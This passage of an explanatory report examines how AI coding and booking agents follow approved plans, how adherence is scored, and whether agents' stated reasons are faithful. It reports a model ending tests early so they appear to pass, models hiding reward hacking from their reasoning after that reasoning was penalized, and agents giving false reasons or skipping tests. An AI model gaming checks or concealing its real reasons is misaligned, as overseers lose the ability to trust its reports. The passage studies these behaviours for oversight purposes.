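Many coding agents also work from a general plan that their developers put in the instructions. *From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs of one such agent, SWE-agent, powered by four older models. SWE-agent's standard plan for fixing a bug has four phases: find the relevant code, reproduce the bug with a new test, patch the code and validate the patch.

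They score each run between 0 and 1:

compliance = (coverage × order × fidelity)^(1/3)

- *Coverage* is the share of the planned phases that occur at least once.
- *Order* is the largest share of the planned phases that first occur in the planned sequence.
- *Fidelity* is the number of planned phases divided by the number of different phases in the plan and the run combined, so it falls when the agent adds something new.

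An agent that reproduces the bug before looking for the relevant code, then patches and validates, covers all four phases. Only three are in sequence, so it scores (1 × 0.75 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.91. An agent that finds the code, patches it and stops has skipped half the plan, including every test. Its coverage and order are both 0.5, so it still scores (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3) = 0.63.

The scores below come from runs in which the agent received the standard plan again every five steps. These reminders raised DeepSeek-V3's compliance but made little difference to the other models' scores.

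| Model | Runs that fixed the bug | Runs that didn't |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral-small | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.71 | 0.42 |

The models departed from the plan in different ways. Devstral-small covered the phases in order but also ran the project's existing tests, which the plan didn't mention. DeepSeek-V3 added almost nothing but often skipped or reordered phases. GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug on easy problems and followed the plan more closely on hard ones.

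GPT-5 mini's behaviour makes it difficult to tell from compliance scores whether following the plan helps. Without reminders, compliance was significantly higher in successful runs for Devstral-small and DeepSeek-R1, but not for DeepSeek-V3. For GPT-5 mini it was slightly higher in failed runs, probably because the hard problems on which it followed the plan were also the ones it was most likely to fail. Liu and colleagues therefore changed the plan itself and compared the results:

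| Change | Effect on the number of bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| No plan | Lower for all four models, slightly for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini and sharply for DeepSeek-R1 |
| Plan without reproduction or without validation | Often lower than with no plan at all |
| Existing tests added at the start and end | Lower for the DeepSeek models, with little change for the others |
| Patch before reproducing the bug | Somewhat lower for Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini, almost unchanged for DeepSeek-V3 |
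| Standard plan repeated every five steps | Higher for all four models |

An incomplete plan may be worse than no plan because the agent treats the missing phase as something it shouldn't do. Devstral-small and GPT-5 mini reproduced the bug more consistently with no plan than with a plan that left out reproducing it. DeepSeek-R1's results are harder to interpret because, when the plan left out reproduction, it wrote its commands in the wrong format in 349 of about 500 runs, so much of its decline came from failure to use its tools correctly.

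Removing the plan also shows that an agent can benefit from a plan it doesn't follow closely. The two DeepSeek models followed the plan less closely than the others, but their performance fell more when it was removed. Without it, they tended to go straight from finding the code to patching it.

Compliance averaged 13 per cent lower on SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of bugs that the models are less likely to have seen in training. That comparison covers only 31 problems.

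This kind of score is too coarse to check whether an agent followed a strategy that a user approved. Any change to the code counts as a patch, so an agent that used a design the user had rejected could still score 1.

### Removing a plan or reversing it

One way to measure a plan's influence is to remove it and see whether the agent acts differently. *The Default Trap* (Li, Ning and Kong, 2026) shows that this test can make an agent look unresponsive to plans even when it would follow almost any plan it received.

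The experiment used situations in which an agent had two useful things to look up, A and B, and the order didn't affect the task. In one, the agent could compare hotels by rating or by price. Each situation had a pair of plans that were identical except for the phrase that set the priority. The figures below come from 96 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, with an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

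| Agent's instructions | How often it chose A |
|---|---|
| Plan with A first | 90.89% |
| No plan | 84.90% |
| Plan with B first | 0.26% |

Removing the A-first plan changes the agent's choice by 90.89 − 84.90 = 5.99 percentage points, so the plan seems to have had little influence. Replacing it with the B-first plan changes the choice by 90.89 − 0.26 = 90.63 points. The two results fit together exactly:

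90.63 = 5.99 + 84.64

Here 84.64 is the difference between having no plan and having the B-first plan. The agent already chose A about 85 per cent of the time, so an A-first plan could have raised that share by at most about 15 points. A researcher who tested only the A-first plan might therefore conclude that the agent ignores plans, even though the B-first plan changed how often it chose B by 91 points.

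The small figure is still correct, since deleting the A-first plan would make little difference to what this agent did. But it doesn't show whether the agent would follow a different plan, so the switching test is more relevant to a user who is about to edit one. If the Milan agent always checks flights first, removing the instruction "check flights first" wouldn't show whether the user's edits have any effect, but changing it to "check trains first" would.

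Li and colleagues then looked at where the agent's default came from. In 40 tasks, A was the first record in a customer's list of orders or reservations and B was the last. When the agent had no plan, reversing only the list order cut the share of runs in which it chose A by 63 to 98 percentage points across three models and two kinds of task. For Luna in the shop tasks, that share fell from 96.7 per cent to zero. When the agent had a plan, switching the plan's priority still changed how often it chose A by at least 96.7 percentage points in either list order.

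These agents followed their plans far more reliably than Oota and colleagues' agents did, but the test was much easier because it involved only one lookup near the start of the task and the plan stayed in view throughout. A single sentence setting the priority worked nearly as well as a full plan, shifting the agents' choices by 87 to 100 points in the shop and airline tasks. The results are good evidence that an agent will act on a clear priority for its next decision, but they don't show that it will remember a ten-step plan.

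Acting on the priority didn't clearly improve the outcome either. In 1,080 runs that continued to the end of the task, the plans strongly affected the first lookup in most groups. Success in the shop and airline tasks changed by between −6.7 and +5.1 percentage points compared with no plan, and every confidence interval included or touched zero. In one group of office, travel and messaging tasks, an agent built on Gemini succeeded every time without a plan but only 86 and 81 per cent of the time with the two plans, though the group's 12 tasks are too few to show that plans are harmful.

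### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

The list experiment by Li and colleagues shows how an agent's explanation could be wrong, although they didn't ask their agents for explanations. An agent might say that it looked at an order first because it seemed the most urgent, when it actually did so because the order was at the top of the list. The agent would still do exactly what it had declared, so no measure of plan adherence would detect the false explanation.

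A false reason matters because the user relies on it to predict the agent's other choices. The Milan agent says it chose the evening flight because punctuality matters more than cost. If it really chose that flight because it appeared first in the search results, the traveller can't expect the agent to prioritise punctuality for her next meeting.

In 2023, Turpin and others identified influences on a model's answers that its written explanations left out, and Lanham and others altered a model's written reasoning to see how much its answer changed. If the answer stays the same, the reasoning probably didn't produce it.

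Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025) reports tests of whether a model's chain of thought is faithful. According to Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), the researchers slipped a hint about the answer into the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet switched its answer to match the hint, its written reasoning mentioned using the hint only one time in four on average. In the other cases, the reasoning left out something that had influenced the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is now an old model, and the test used questions with hints rather than plans, so the figure doesn't measure how often agents explain their strategies honestly today.

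Incomplete reasoning can still be informative. Naru News also describes OpenAI research from 2025 on a model that ended software tests early so they would appear to pass. A monitor that saw only the model's actions caught 60 per cent of these cases, and one that also read its reasoning caught 95 per cent. But when researchers penalized another model for what it wrote in its reasoning, it stopped mentioning cheating and continued to cheat, though less than before.

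Google saw a similar effect when it analysed an existing training run in which the scoring took the model's written reasoning into account. Some of the model's solutions were shortcuts known as reward hacks, which earn a high score in training without doing the task properly. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

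| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words associated with reward hacking in the reasoning | Down 61% |
| Features of solutions associated with reward hacking | Up 26% |
| Reward hacks that the reasoning didn't mention | From 11.2% to 36.4% of all reward hacks |

Anyone judging the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving. In a comparable run where the training process no longer had access to the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the beginning. The pressure on the reasoning is therefore the likely cause, although the evidence comes from one small run that was not part of any production model. Even at the end, the model's reasoning mentioned nearly two thirds of its reward hacks.

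Google can avoid training on a model's private reasoning. A strategy explanation is harder to shield from training because it is written for people to read, and they may rate it. If users prefer plans with respectable reasons, training on their ratings could teach an agent to omit less respectable ones, such as a sales deal with an airline. None of these experiments tested this, but the risk is a reason not to train agents' explanations on user ratings alone.

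Written reasoning may also become less useful for checking explanations. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that OpenAI's Astra model would use a technique called recurrent depth, which lets it work outside the step-by-step thinking typical of reasoning models. As a model does more of its work this way, a reader could find less of that work in the text.

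A user or tester who can't see inside the model can still check a stated reason by changing the fact it depends on, much as Li and colleagues changed the priority. If the Milan agent says it chose the evening flight because the meeting starts at 09:30, a tester could give it the same request with a 14:00 start. If the agent still booked the evening flight and the hotel, that would cast doubt on its stated reason.

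One such test wouldn't settle the question. The agent might have had another good reason for choosing the evening flight, though it should have mentioned that reason. It might also choose differently by chance. When Li and colleagues gave agents the same plan twice, the outcomes differed in up to 18 per cent of cases, so a tester would need to run both versions several times.

### When departing from the plan makes sense

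An agent can also depart from an honest plan for a good reason. The anthropologist Lucy Suchman argued in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987) that plans are a resource people use to deal with circumstances and don't determine what people do. On this view, the agent that looked on a second countertop for the mug was using its plan properly.

Liu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about coding agents. They recommend monitoring compliance but not trying to maximize it, because an agent can usefully adapt a plan to the task. When they told Devstral-small to patch the code before reproducing the bug, it often reproduced the bug first anyway, which is normally the better order. Running the project's existing tests lowered its compliance score, even though these tests help catch mistakes.

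Agents sometimes failed because they followed the plan. Without a plan, each model fixed between 11 and 34 bugs that it had not fixed with the standard one. Most of these differences were due to chance, but between 4 and 16 per model remained when the researchers repeated the runs with the standard plan. In these cases, the agent had followed the instruction to reproduce the bug, written a faulty test and then kept changing the patch to pass it. Without the instruction, it skipped the test and wrote a correct patch. The model may have remembered the solution from its training data, so this doesn't prove that skipping the test was wise.

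Other departures aren't justified by anything the agent has learned. An agent that patches the code and stops without testing it saves itself work but leaves the user with untested code. A compliance score alone doesn't show whether a departure was sensible, because it records what the agent did but not what it had learned by then.

### What to report after a departure

The user needs to know about a departure when it affects something she relied on in approving the plan. Felder and colleagues' rule that an agent should ask again if the plan's scope, assumptions or evidence change is a good starting point, and Bansal and colleagues' advice about irreversible actions helps to decide when a report afterwards is enough. For the Milan trip, the two together might work like this:

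| What the agent discovers | What it should do |
|---|---|
| The 18:30 flight is full, but one at 19:15 costs the same. | Book it and report the new time. |
| All the evening flights are full. | Ask before booking anything, since the early flight and the night train carry the risk she wanted to avoid. |
| Thursday's early flight has sold out. | Tell her before paying for the evening flight, because she no longer has a backup. |

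The sold-out early flight is the easiest to overlook because it doesn't change any step. The agent could still book the evening flight, the hotel and the taxi as planned and score perfectly for adherence, even though it had lost part of its reason for recommending the evening flight. An agent therefore has to keep checking its reasons as well as its steps.

In a useful report, the agent would name the part of the approved plan that changed, what it found, what it did instead and how this affects the cost, the timing and the remaining steps. It should also tell the user what she can still undo. Instead of only "I changed your flight", the agent could write "The 18:30 flight was full, so I booked the 19:15 at the same price. You can cancel for free until midnight", which gives her enough to decide whether to object.

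The report should also include steps the agent skipped, since a list of completed work won't reveal them. The agent shouldn't be the only source, because it may not mention these steps or may give a false reason for skipping them. A program like Oota and colleagues' order check could compare the approved plan with the log of actions and list every step it couldn't match. It would raise some false alarms, given how often even people disagreed about the same runs, but plans with specific steps would reduce them. Checking whether an agent booked a refundable room for Wednesday night is much easier than checking whether it "arranged suitable accommodation".
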